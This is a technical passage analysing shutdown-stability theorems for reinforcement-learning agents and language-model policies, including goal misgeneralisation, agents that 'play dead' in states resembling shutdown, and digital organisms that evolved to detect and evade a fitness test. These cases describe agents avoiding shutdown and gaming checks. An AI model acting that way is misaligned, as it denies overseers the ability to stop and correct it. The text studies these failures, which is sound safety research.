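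In a Markov decision process the opponent is part of the environment, so an agent that is near-optimal against ordinary opponents may be far from optimal against an unusual one. Near-optimality also has to hold in every state, including positions that arise only if somebody steers the game towards them, so a record of wins against strong players can't establish it.

However, developers can sometimes use a tight upper limit on the best possible value instead of the exact value. For example, no reward in WORK and OFF is above 0, so no policy can be worth more than 0, and an agent whose average value from WORK is above −0.25 must be within 0.25 of the best. Developers must still measure the agent's value from every state, which is easy with two states but infeasible with billions.

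### Near-optimal for which reward?

Developers usually measure an agent's average performance over many situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that an agent can be near-optimal by this measure and still pursue the wrong goal, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. They consider a true goal and a proxy goal for which the same behaviour is best in most training situations. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which following the proxy can lose the agent more than $C$ in total reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. Let $\beta$ be the larger share of such situations in deployment. For any margin $\varepsilon$ of at least $\alpha$, some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average in training, follows the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average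 there.

Suppose an order to shut down comes in 1 per cent of training runs. An agent that does its work and ignores every such order loses at most 0.01 on average, so it passes a test that allows a loss of 0.01. If orders come in half of all deployment runs and the agent loses more than 0.8 by ignoring one, its average there is more than 0.4 below the best possible.

This agent is not a counterexample to the stability theorem, because it does badly in the states where it has received a shutdown order, and the theorem requires near-optimality there. The danger is that its developers would believe the theorem applied. Gunter and colleagues concede that their model does not remove the problem of goal misgeneralisation.

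The proof shows only that such a policy exists, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training produces one. In one experiment, a simulated mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. When trained on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the mazes. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, having the cheese elsewhere about 1 per cent of the time was enough to prevent the equivalent mistake.

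One proposal is to train the agent against the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy in some situation is how far its value falls short of the best policy's value there. An adversary looks for the situations with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best average value for any mix of the same situations. This guarantee is much closer to what the stability theorem needs, but it still covers value only from the start of each situation, not from every state along the way.

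However, the adversary needs a measure of how well the best policy would do, so the guarantee is again strongest where the developer can already compute this. In the experiments, the most robust method used a graph algorithm to compute the exact answer for each maze. Agents trained this way learned the right goal even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished it from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included this method to simulate better estimates of regret than are available in practice. When the same adversary had to estimate the best result from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex of the three games, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

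Turner raises a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that try to maximise reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish, but the robot need never pursue the reward itself. Some learning algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy, but Turner replies that the proofs assume conditions that real training does not meet, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

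Paul Christiano disagrees in the comments on the essay. He argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour reward-seeking. Steve Byrnes replies that a capable agent that already cares about the task might avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward instead. Turner limits his essay to one family of training methods and says that he has not analysed language models that go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, which are now the most important case.

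An agent is near-optimal if it earns nearly the maximum reward, whether or not it cares about reward. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with the theorem's premise in an environment where the agent has had plenty of training, but it removes the main reason to expect the agent to stay near-optimal after a change. In WORK and OFF, an agent with a strong habit of shutting down would keep doing so even if continuing began to earn more reward, and an agent with a habit of working would keep working however much reward it lost. The theorem covers neither agent. If Christiano is right, the premise is more realistic, but the agent's pursuit of reward would also make it stop shutting down as soon as continuing earned more.

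Gunter and colleagues point out that the theorem would apply even to an agent with a known reward its developers dislike, if the agent's goals favour shutdown, for instance because it heavily discounts the future. Suppose that working earns 0.2 per step and shutting down earns a single reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever is worth 2, so the agent never shuts down. With a discount factor of 0.5, working forever is worth 0.4, so the agent shuts down immediately. A misgeneralised goal that leads to shutdown in this way would be acceptable, as long as the developers knew what it was.

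There is some evidence that developers could work it out. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, most of them with a second target after the first. They then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together, and recorded which one it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, so the agents behaved as if they had fairly consistent goals.

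But the agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second, even when the second target lacked them, so their goals were not simply the latest training reward. Developers who applied the theorem to the reward from the last stage of training would have used the wrong reward function. The inferred scores would be a better guide, but they mispredict about one pair in ten. Predicting which object an agent usually prefers is also much easier than showing that the agent comes within a fixed margin of the best value from every state.

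## States that resemble shutdown but can be left

The stability theorem for near-optimal policies requires the new environment's shutdown states to be isolated from all others. Gunter and colleagues show that the theorem is false without this condition. Their counterexample adds a state that the agent can leave but that has almost the same rewards and transitions as shutdown. They call entering this state "playing dead".

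The construction requires a state outside shutdown with a positive value, but WORK has a value of 0. Suppose the agent instead gets a one-time reward of 1 for handing in its work as it shuts down, while continuing still gives a reward of −0.1. WORK then has a value of 1, and every policy within 0.5 of the best value still reaches OFF within about 4.3 steps on average.

### A state that leaks

The model can also include a state called SLEEP. If the agent chooses "shut down" in SLEEP, it gets a reward of 0 and stays there, just as it would stay in OFF. But "continue" gives a small reward δ and returns the agent to WORK with probability δ. If δ is 0.001, an agent that keeps choosing "continue" takes 1,000 steps on average to leave, and it has a 90 per cent chance of still being in SLEEP after 100 steps.

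Only "continue" has different effects in SLEEP and OFF. It pays 0.001 more in SLEEP, and it sends 0.001 of the probability to WORK. If no two states are more than 1 apart, the distance $d$ between SLEEP and OFF satisfies

$$d \le 0.1 \times 0.001 + 0.9\,(0.999\,d + 0.001 \times 1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \le \frac{0.001}{0.1009} \approx 0.01.$$

The general bound is $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$, which approaches 0 as δ does. In our example, WORK and OFF are only about 0.1 apart, so the actual distance between SLEEP and OFF is about 0.0019. This distance is so small because the bisimulation distance discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a difference that appears after 1,000 steps counts less than $10^{-45}$ times as much as one that appears now.

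Gunter and colleagues complete the counterexample by redirecting every transition into OFF so that it leads to SLEEP. Their Theorem 5.10 applies to an $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe environment with one shutdown state, where all rewards are 0, and requires δ to be below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(10|S|)$. The new environment differs from the old one by at most a constant multiple of ε, but no near-optimal policy in it ever reaches the shutdown state. With a margin of 0.5 and two original states, δ must be below 0.0025, so 0.001 is small enough.

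The proof first bounds the distance between SLEEP and OFF, as above. The original working states hardly change, because their rewards are the same and their transitions differ only in leading to SLEEP instead of OFF. Gunter and colleagues bound the resulting distance between the environments by a multiple of $N\gamma\delta$, which grows with the time to shutdown. A bound that doesn't depend on $N$ is also possible. Each working state is at most 0.9 times as far from its old version as SLEEP is from OFF, so the distance between the environments is at most $d$.

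The printed proof ends with the claim that near-optimal policies will keep returning to the original working states. This is true of the optimal policy but not of every near-optimal one. An agent that enters SLEEP and always chooses "shut down" there will never leave, and it gives up only about 0.019 in value. The theorem still holds, because this agent never reaches OFF.

No policy can reach OFF, because the construction removed every transition into it. Even an agent that tries to shut down will fail, so the failure comes from the environment and doesn't depend on the policy being near-optimal. The broken off switch in the earlier example also made shutdown impossible, but it changed the environment by 0.09. Theorem 5.10 shows that an arbitrarily small change can do the same.

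### When the agent can choose

A variant in which the agent can reach both OFF and SLEEP is more informative about shutdown avoidance. In this variant, WORK has two buttons, "shut down" and "suspend", which both give a reward of 1 and lead to OFF. After the change, "suspend" leads to SLEEP, while "shut down" still leads to OFF. The distance between the old and new environments is again about 0.0019.

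OFF is worth 0. For an agent that always chooses "continue" in SLEEP, and for which WORK is worth about 1, the value $v$ of SLEEP satisfies

$$v = 0.001 + 0.9\,(0.999\,v + 0.001 \times 1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{0.0019}{0.1009} \approx 0.019.$$

About half of this comes from the small rewards and half from the chance of returning to WORK. The optimal agent therefore presses "suspend". Whenever it gets back to WORK, it hands in its work for another reward of 1 and presses "suspend" again, so it never reaches OFF.

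A near-optimal agent may press either button, since choosing "shut down" loses only about 0.017. If it chooses between them at random each time and always tries to leave SLEEP, it takes an average of about 1,000 steps to reach OFF. Some near-optimal agents shut down on the first step. But $(N, \varepsilon)$-safety must hold for all of them, so the new environment fails it for every $N$.

Both versions prove that the stability theorem needs the isolation condition. The printed version shows that a tiny change can remove shutdown entirely, but it doesn't show what agents prefer. In the variant, real shutdown is one button press away and the best policy still avoids it. However, the incentive to avoid it is so weak that a slight habit of pressing "shut down" would outweigh it in a real agent.

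Removing the incentive would not make the environment safe. If the reward for "continue" in SLEEP were -0.001 instead of 0.001, staying in SLEEP forever would be worth 0, the same as OFF. Under some optimal policies, the agent would then press "suspend" and stay in SLEEP. It would behave as if it were off, but by the definition it would never have shut down, because it could still leave.

The isolation condition excludes both versions. In each, SLEEP is as far from OFF as the new environment is from the old one. That distance would have to be both below the theorem's limit on the change and above the limit's square root, which is impossible because the limit is less than 1.

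### Is playing dead a form of deception?

Gunter and colleagues call this example deceptive behaviour, because the optimal agent follows the same path as before, stays in the imitation state for a long time and then returns to the rest of the environment. They compare it to digital organisms, small self-copying programs that mutate and compete.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the original account. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations without also evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the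 organisms had evolved to stop copying when they recognised them.

Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

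*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) describes the episode as an example of a "treacherous turn", in which a system learns to detect monitoring and hides unwanted behaviour while it is being monitored. This fits the organisms well, but not the agent in Theorem 5.10, which has no test to detect. The agent is more like the organisms that acted at random, since a single check could miss either. The remedy is similar too. Operators would have to keep watching a machine that appears to be off. If it wakes with probability 0.001 per step, watching for 100 steps catches it about 10 per cent of the time, and 3,000 steps about 95 per cent.

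Whether either case is deception depends partly on the definition. According to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), a deceiver intentionally causes another agent's decision, and that agent has a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, do not require intention, but the receiver must form a mistaken belief and act on it in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, counts behaviour as deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead, even without intention or benefit. A behaviour's function is the past effect that made it spread or persist. A hog-nosed snake that plays dead is deceptive in this sense, because the behaviour persisted through its effect on predators.

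Theorem 5.10 doesn't describe deception under any of these definitions, because the model doesn't include anyone's beliefs. The agent would prefer SLEEP even if no one were there to observe it. A small bisimulation distance also doesn't mean that two states look alike to an observer. The distance compares only rewards and transitions, so a machine in SLEEP could have all its lights on even if SLEEP is close to shutdown by this measure.

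The example could become one of deception if it included an operator who unplugs any agent that looks awake. SLEEP would then protect the agent by giving the operator a false belief, which is enough to count as deception for Chen and colleagues. For Krstić, it would also matter why the agent had the habit. The agent would be deceptive if training reinforced sleeping because it misled operators, but if training reinforced it because of the small rewards, the agent would have misled the operator by accident. The digital organisms come closer to meeting this standard, since stopping became common because it got mutants past the test. However, the test was an automatic filter, and the only person with a false belief was Ofria.

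### What isolation rules out in practice

Real computers have many states that resemble being off. The table shows how far some of them are from OFF in our example, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| State | Distance from OFF |
|---|---|
| Suspended process that resumes with probability 0.001 per step | 0.0009 |
| Timer that restarts the agent in 100 steps | 0.000003 |
| Agent off, with a copy running elsewhere that does not affect its reward | 0 |
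| Agent off, with a copy whose earnings of 0.1 per step count as its reward | 0.1 |

For the original WORK and OFF, the proof of the stability theorem needed a δ of about 0.00005. Even a change that small requires a gap of more than 0.007 between OFF and every other state, so only the last row of the table would meet the requirement. The distance gives less weight to later restarts. The timer's restart in 100 steps is certain, but it counts about 300 times less than a suspended process that will probably stay suspended much longer, because that process might resume on the next step.

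A modeller may want a stricter definition of shutdown, under which an agent with a surviving copy (third row) has not shut down. But if the copy makes no difference to the agent's own rewards or later transitions, the state is bisimilar to OFF, and no threshold on the bisimulation distance can separate the two. Nor can a threshold separate OFF from the state of an agent that switched itself off after a deadline. The distance depends only on rewards and transitions from a state onward, so it cannot separate two permanent states that differ only in what the agent did before reaching them.

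Developers would also have to check isolation in the deployment environment, including states that nobody designed. They could remove the suspend function and disable restart timers, but an operating system, a cloud provider or another agent might offer something similar that a search of the test environment wouldn't find.

### Marking shutdown by its rewards

The distance depends partly on rewards, so a designer could try to give shutdown a reward that no other state has. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step outside OFF, including steps in SLEEP. The distance between SLEEP and OFF is then about 0.1 instead of 0.0019. Staying in SLEEP forever is worth −1, so the agent also has a good reason to prefer real shutdown.

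But this penalty discourages useful work. If the agent can also quit without finishing, for a reward of 0, it will abandon any job that takes seven or more steps to yield a reward of 1. This is a mild version of a result from Martin and colleagues, that an agent seeks its own death if all its other rewards are negative.

If a meter applies the penalty and stops when the processor goes idle, it would also stop in SLEEP, and SLEEP would again be almost indistinguishable from OFF. The reward can mark real shutdown only if the system that computes it can already distinguish real shutdown from imitations, including those that first appear in deployment.

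### Marking shutdown by its permanence

The model already treats OFF as permanent, so making it harder to reverse, for instance by deleting the agent's weights, does not help by itself. The danger comes from other states that are nearly permanent. A designer could instead change the distance so that the far future counts for more.

One adjustment is to raise the transition weight $c_T$ above the discount factor. If it goes from 0.9 to 0.999, SLEEP's distance from OFF grows from 0.0019 to just over 0.05, while WORK's stays at 0.1. The proof allows only changes smaller than half the distance between WORK and OFF, or 0.05, so adding SLEEP no longer counts as a small change. However, the reward weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001, so two environments 0.02 apart could have optimal values that differ by 20 instead of 0.2. The adjustment also fails if the leak is slow enough. With δ at one in a million,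 SLEEP is only about 0.0001 from OFF even at the higher transition weight.

A distance without discounting would detect any chance of leaving a state, however small. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies such a distance for Markov chains whose states carry labels instead of rewards. The distance between two states is the probability that their labels ever differ when the two are run side by side, with their random moves coordinated to keep the labels the same for as long as possible. In one example with the same structure as OFF and SLEEP, one state repeats forever and the other leaves with probability ε at each step for a state with a different label. The distance is 0 if ε is 0, but 1, the largest possible, if ε is above 0.

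By this measure, SLEEP would be at the maximum distance of 1 from OFF if the agent tries to leave it. But the distance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the chance of waking is above 0, which is a problem when developers have to estimate that chance. Even if a machine sleeps through a million steps, they can't be sure its chance of waking is exactly 0, so they could not tell whether the distance is 0 or 1.

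Developers can at least find out where such jumps are possible. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two bisimilar states stay close under small changes in the probabilities exactly when one can coordinate their runs so that both are certain to end up in the same state. Two separate permanent states fail this condition because they never meet, so a modeller who merged them as two versions of OFF would be relying on the probability of leaving them being exactly zero. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that checks any pair of states, bisimilar or not.

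Avoiding unsafe merges can leave a much larger model. In one benchmark from the 2025 paper, ordinary merging reduced 111,294 states to 81 in a fifth of a second. Merging only the states that stay close under small changes left 38,770 states and took 49 minutes. These methods also apply only to Markov chains, which have no actions, so developers would have to know the agent's policy to use them.

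## How quickly a fixed policy can become less likely to shut down

Gunter and colleagues' second stability theorem covers a single known policy, such as a given language model. It concerns the policy's shutdown probability, so it needs no reward function. Unlike the theorem for near-optimal policies, it gives a quantitative upper limit on how fast the shutdown probability can fall as the environment changes.

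### A language model as a policy

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Gunter and colleagues turn it into an agent in a Markov decision process as follows:

- A state combines an embedding with side information. The embedding is a list of numbers that one layer of the model computes from its current input. The side information covers facts the model cannot see, such as whether the power switch works.
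- The actions are the tokens.
- The policy is the model itself, so the probability of an action is the probability the model gives to that token.
- The transitions are whatever supplies the model's next input.

Suppose a model runs backups overnight, with instructions to enter the command "halt" when it finishes. The surrounding program adds each token the model produces to the input, which determines the next embedding. Once the model completes a command, the computer runs it and adds the result to the input. The result depends on the environment, since a backup may succeed or the disk may be full. If the command is "halt", the next state is OFF.

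The model's token probabilities depend only on the embedding, so it must act the same way in two states that differ only in their side information. This accounts for partial observation without a belief MDP. Gunter and colleagues suggest taking the embedding from a middle layer, because middle layers contain information that does not appear in the output.

### Measuring the change

The environment can change in two ways. The inputs may differ slightly, which moves the embeddings, or the same action may lead to different states with different probabilities. Gunter and colleagues add the two together:

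$$\|\delta M\|_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|S|\; b\; \|\delta S\|_1 + \|\delta T\|_1.$$

Here $\|\delta S\|_1$ is the total distance the states move, and $\|\delta T\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes in the transition probabilities, over all states and actions. The number $b$ limits how sharply the policy responds when an embedding moves. If an embedding moves by a small distance $m$, the changes in the token probabilities add up to at most $bm$.

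Suppose an agent has three states, WORK, OFF and ESCAPED, and $b$ is 0.2. Rewording the instructions moves the embedding of WORK by 0.01, so the token probabilities change by at most 0.002 in total. The distance between the two environments is ½ × 3 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.003.

This distance distinguishes SLEEP from OFF, which the bisimulation distance treats as nearly the same. Suppose an agent shuts down with probability 0.1 per step, and a change to the environment sends it to SLEEP instead. The probability of moving to OFF falls by 0.1 and the probability of moving to SLEEP rises by 0.1, so the distance between the original and changed environments is 0.2, however unlikely the agent is to leave SLEEP at each step. The theorem for fixed policies therefore needs no isolation condition.

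### Sudden rises and gradual falls

By Theorem 6.5, the shutdown probability can jump upwards after an arbitrarily small change but can fall only gradually. For example, an agent might have a shutdown probability of 0.990 and otherwise end up in ESCAPED. If ESCAPED is then given a one-in-a-million chance per step of leading to OFF, the shutdown probability jumps to 1, although an escaped agent will run for another million steps on average.

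The limit on falls depends on $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities among the working states that can still reach shutdown. With a single working state, $\lambda$ is just the probability of staying there for another step, and $1/(1-\lambda)$ is the average number of steps before the agent leaves. For all sufficiently small changes,

$$\frac{\text{fall in shutdown probability}}{\|\delta M\|_1} \;<\; \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

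where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states.

The table applies the theorem to two agents that differ in how quickly they stop. Each is initially 100 times as likely to shut down as to escape for good. The change adds 0.001 to the per-step chance of escape and subtracts 0.001 from the chance of continuing, so the total change is 0.002.

| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutting down, per step | 0.1 | 0.001 |
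| Chance of escaping, before and after | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.00001, 0.00101 |
| Average steps before it stops or escapes, before the change | 9.9 | 990 |
| Shutdown probability, before and after | 0.990, 0.980 | 0.990, 0.498 |
| Largest fall the theorem allows | 0.216 | 1,963 |

For the fast agent, the theorem's bound on the fall in probability is about 22 times the actual fall. For the slow agent, the bound is 1,963, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

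An agent that stops slowly is more fragile because it runs the extra risk at every step, which means about ten times for the fast agent and hundreds of times for the slow one. This applies only to changes of a fixed absolute size. If the slow agent's chance of escape had doubled, as the fast agent's did, its shutdown probability would also have fallen to 0.980. In the language-model construction each token is a step, so an agent that writes a couple of pages before it halts is a slow one.

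### A tighter bound

The derivation in this subsection is original to this reference. It gives a limit that is much smaller than the published one and holds for changes of any size.

Let $n_i$ be the average number of visits the agent makes to working state $i$, and let $h_j$ be the probability that it ever shuts down once it is in state $j$. This is 1 for OFF and 0 for ESCAPED. If the environment changes so that a visit to $i$ leads to $j$ slightly more often, each visit adds that extra probability times $h_j$. To first order, the change in the shutdown probability is therefore

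$$\delta \mathcal{S} \approx \sum_i n_i \sum_j \delta P_{ij}\, h_j .$$

The predicted change in shutdown probability is the expected number of visits to a state, times the change in its transition probabilities, times the shutdown probability of the destination. The fast agent visits WORK 9.9 times on average. At each visit, a 0.001 chance of staying in WORK, where its shutdown probability is 0.990, becomes a 0.001 chance of moving to ESCAPED, where it is 0. The predicted fall is 9.9 × 0.001 × 0.990 = 0.0098, and the actual fall is 0.0097.

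The general limit follows from the fact that the transition probabilities out of a state must still add up to 1, so the increases equal the decreases. In the worst case, half of the total change is the probability that moves from certain shutdown to certain escape. This is an instance of a standard inequality, by which an expected value changes by at most half the range of the function times the total change in the probabilities. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses this inequality in a proof about simulators.

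It remains to limit the visits. Write $Q$ for the table of transition probabilities among the working states. The entries of $(I-Q)^{-1}$ are the expected numbers of visits to each state from each starting state, as *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains. When a table has no negative entries, no entry on its diagonal can exceed its largest eigenvalue, which here is $1/(1-\lambda)$. The diagonal counts visits by an agent that starts in the state itself, and an agent that starts elsewhere makes no more visits on average, since it has to get there first. So

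$$\text{fall in shutdown probability} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\cdot\|\delta P\|_1,$$

where $\|\delta P\|_1$ is the total change in the agent's transition probabilities.

This limit holds for changes of any size. The formula for $\delta\mathcal{S}$ becomes exact if $h_j$ is the shutdown probability after the change instead of before, as long as the change doesn't let any state reach shutdown that couldn't before. If it does, the shutdown probability is at least as high as the formula gives. In both cases $h_j$ lies between 0 and 1, so the rest of the argument still holds. For the slow agent, the first-order formula predicts a fall of 0.98, while the exact formula gives the true fall of 0.493.

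The tighter bound allows a fall of 0.0099 for the fast agent and 0.990 for the slow one. The second figure is exact for the worst change of this size, which takes the 0.001 from the slow agent's chance of shutting down rather than from its chance of continuing. The agent then never shuts down. The factor of one half therefore cannot be improved.

### Where the published proof goes wrong

Theorem 6.5 is true because its limit is always at least four times the limit just derived, but the printed proof contains two invalid steps.

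In one step, Gunter and colleagues expand powers of $P + \delta P$ with the binomial theorem, which assumes that multiplying $P$ and $\delta P$ in either order gives the same result. This is usually false for tables of transition probabilities. *Information Geometry of Absorbing Markov-Chain and Discriminative Random Walks* (2026) correctly writes the sensitivity of such a chain as a sum of terms $M^k \dot{M} M^{\ell}$, with the change $\dot{M}$ in the middle. The powers before the change add up to the expected visits, and those after it add up to the shutdown probability from the new state, which cannot exceed 1. Gunter and colleagues move all the powers to the same side, so they get $1/(1-\lambda)$ squared when a single factor is enough.

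The other step wrongly treats the largest eigenvalue of a matrix as a limit on how much the matrix can enlarge a vector. Suppose an agent passes once through each of 100 working states in a row and then shuts down. Every eigenvalue of $Q$ is 0, so the largest eigenvalue of $(I-Q)^{-1}$ is 1, but the first row of $(I-Q)^{-1}$ adds up to 100, the number of steps the agent takes to shut down.

The tighter bound holds in this example because it limits the visits to each state separately. If each of the 100 states gains an escape chance of 0.001, the total change is 0.2 and the bound on the fall in shutdown probability is 0.1. The actual fall is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095.

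### Applying the bound to text

A language model resembles the agent that passes through 100 states in a row, because its input grows with every token. If each state records the whole text, the agent never returns to an earlier state until the text overflows the model's memory. As long as no state repeats, $\lambda$ is 0 no matter how long the agent works. The length of the run instead affects the distance, which adds up changes over all the states.

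But this sum includes every text the model might have produced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts. The published distance adds up the movement of all of them and multiplies the total by half the number of states. The limit on the fall is also proportional to the number of shutdown states, and every text that ends in "halt" could count as one. In the small example, recording which of 24 farewell messages the fast agent displays would raise its limit from 0.216 to 5.2 without changing the agent's behavior.

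None of these factors is necessary. Moving the embedding of a state by $m$ changes its transition probabilities by at most $bm$ in total, without the factor of $|S|/2$. States that the agent never visits contribute nothing, and a change in what follows a token matters only in proportion to how often the model emits it. If every visited embedding moves by at most $m$, and the environment's replies change by at most $c$ in total at each step, then

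$$\text{fall in shutdown probability} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,(b\,m + c),$$

where $T$ is the average number of steps the agent spends working. Developers can estimate $T$ by running the model in a sandbox. For an agent that works for 1,000 tokens with $bm + c = 0.0001$, the limit is 0.05.

Using $T$ also avoids a weakness of $\lambda$, which is set by the slowest part of the environment even if the agent hardly ever goes there. When the fast agent has a one-in-a-million route from ESCAPED back to OFF, ESCAPED counts as a state that can reach shutdown, so $1/(1-\lambda)$ is a million. Closing the route changes the transition probabilities by only 0.000002 and lowers the shutdown probability from 1 to 0.990, but the bound based on $\lambda$ allows it to fall to 0. The agent seldom reaches ESCAPED, so it makes only about 9,900 visits there on average, and counting those visits gives the right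 answer.

Gunter and colleagues suggest extending their result to compare a model before and after fine-tuning with human feedback, which usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the token probabilities move. The tighter bound already covers this case, since it applies whether the input or the weights change the probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $k$ limits the total change in the probabilities to $\sqrt{2k}$. The shutdown probability can fall by up to half that limit per step, which is 0.07 if the divergence is 0.01 at every token, so the bound gives no guarantee after about 15 tokens.

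Deployment may also start from different states than testing. Gunter and colleagues prove that the shutdown probability varies smoothly with the distribution of starting states, since it is an average over them. Their printed bound on the change uses the Euclidean distance between the two distributions and is wrong when there are many states. Suppose testing starts evenly from 50 states that always lead to shutdown, and deployment from 50 others that never do. The Euclidean distance is 0.2, but the shutdown probability falls from 1 to 0. A correct bound is half the sum of the absolute changes in the starting probabilities, which equals 1 here.

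### Earlier results on Markov chains

Once the policy is fixed, the model is a Markov chain, and the question is how much the probability of reaching some state changes when the transition probabilities are slightly off. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) answers this with a condition number $\kappa$. If a system reaches its target with probability $p$ and the transition probabilities change by a small total $\Delta$, the new probability of reaching the target is within about $\kappa\Delta$ of $p$.

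One of the paper's examples is a frog that hops between four rocks. From either of the first two rocks, it lands on the four rocks with probabilities 3/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The fourth rock represents OFF and the third represents ESCAPED, so the frog succeeds if it reaches the fourth without landing on the third. Starting from the first rock, it succeeds half the time and visits the first rock 1.75 times on average. If only the hop probabilities from the first rock change, the formula for $\delta\mathcal{S}$ gives a condition number of ½ × 1.75 = 0.875. Moving 0.01 of probability from the fourth rock to the third is a total change of 0.02, and it lowers the chance of success by 0.0175, from 0.5 to 0.4825. Theorem 6.5 gives an upper bound of 0.12 on this decrease.

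Reinforcement learning has a close relative of these bounds, the simulation lemma, which limits how wrong a policy's value can be when the model of the environment is wrong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities from each state are off by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total, the classic version limits the error to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Theorem 6.5 also has a square, but here one of the two factors is present only because values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. The error as a share of the largest possible value is at most half the horizon times the change. The tighter bound on shutdown has the same form.

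Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma's classic bound is very loose over long horizons. It implicitly assumes that the model can misplace a further $\epsilon_T$ of probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. They instead track how much the model's state distribution still overlaps with the true one. With a discount factor of 0.999 and $\epsilon_T = 0.002$, this lowers the bound on the error from 999 to 500, out of a possible 1,000.

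The same improvement is not possible for shutdown in general, because an agent's horizon here depends partly on its chance of shutting down. A change in the environment can remove that chance, as in the worst case for the slow agent. In the simulation lemma, the horizon depends on the discount factor, which errors in the transitions cannot change.

A bound by Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, does not depend on stopping time at all. If no transition probability changes by more than a proportion $r$, and no transition appears or disappears, the probability of reaching a target in a chain with $|S|$ states changes by at most

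$$(1+r)^{2|S|} - 1.$$

Suppose the slow agent divides its time evenly between MORNING and AFTERNOON, with the same chances of shutdown and escape in both. If its probability of moving from MORNING to AFTERNOON rises by 0.005 per step, its shutdown probability does not change, because the two states are equally safe. The bound based on $\lambda$ allows a fall of almost 5, while Chatterjee's allows only 0.08. For the fast agent, whose chance of escape doubles, the bound based on $\lambda$ is tighter, at 0.0099 compared with 63 for Chatterjee's.

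The condition that no transition appears or disappears is essential. Chatterjee's counterexample has two states that the system never leaves. Adding a transition from the first to the second with probability $\varepsilon$ raises the chance of ending up in the second state from 0 to 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the second state is OFF, this is the upward jump in Theorem 6.5. If the first is OFF, the change turns it into a state like SLEEP, which Theorem 6.5 excludes by assuming that the agent can never leave a shutdown state in either environment.

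### Are language models smooth enough?

Theorem 6.5 assumes that the policy has a bounded derivative near the states, so that a small change in the embedding cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in the token probabilities. Gunter and colleagues call this a strong restriction but say that language models and all other models trained by backpropagation satisfy it. Backpropagation uses derivatives but doesn't guarantee that they are bounded. For example, $x^2$ has a derivative everywhere, but that derivative grows without limit as $x$ increases.

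Researchers usually describe a function's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. Self-attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, has no such constant over all possible inputs. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the bound on this factor grows with the length of the text and the size of the numbers that represent it. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this not a major limitation in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs, which are necessarily bounded.

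That answer is enough for the theorem, which needs a bound only near a finite set of states. But an agent's text gets longer as it works, so the best available bound gets worse as the risk of escape accumulates. Sharper local bounds exist. For example, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives one that depends on how the model spreads its attention over the tokens.

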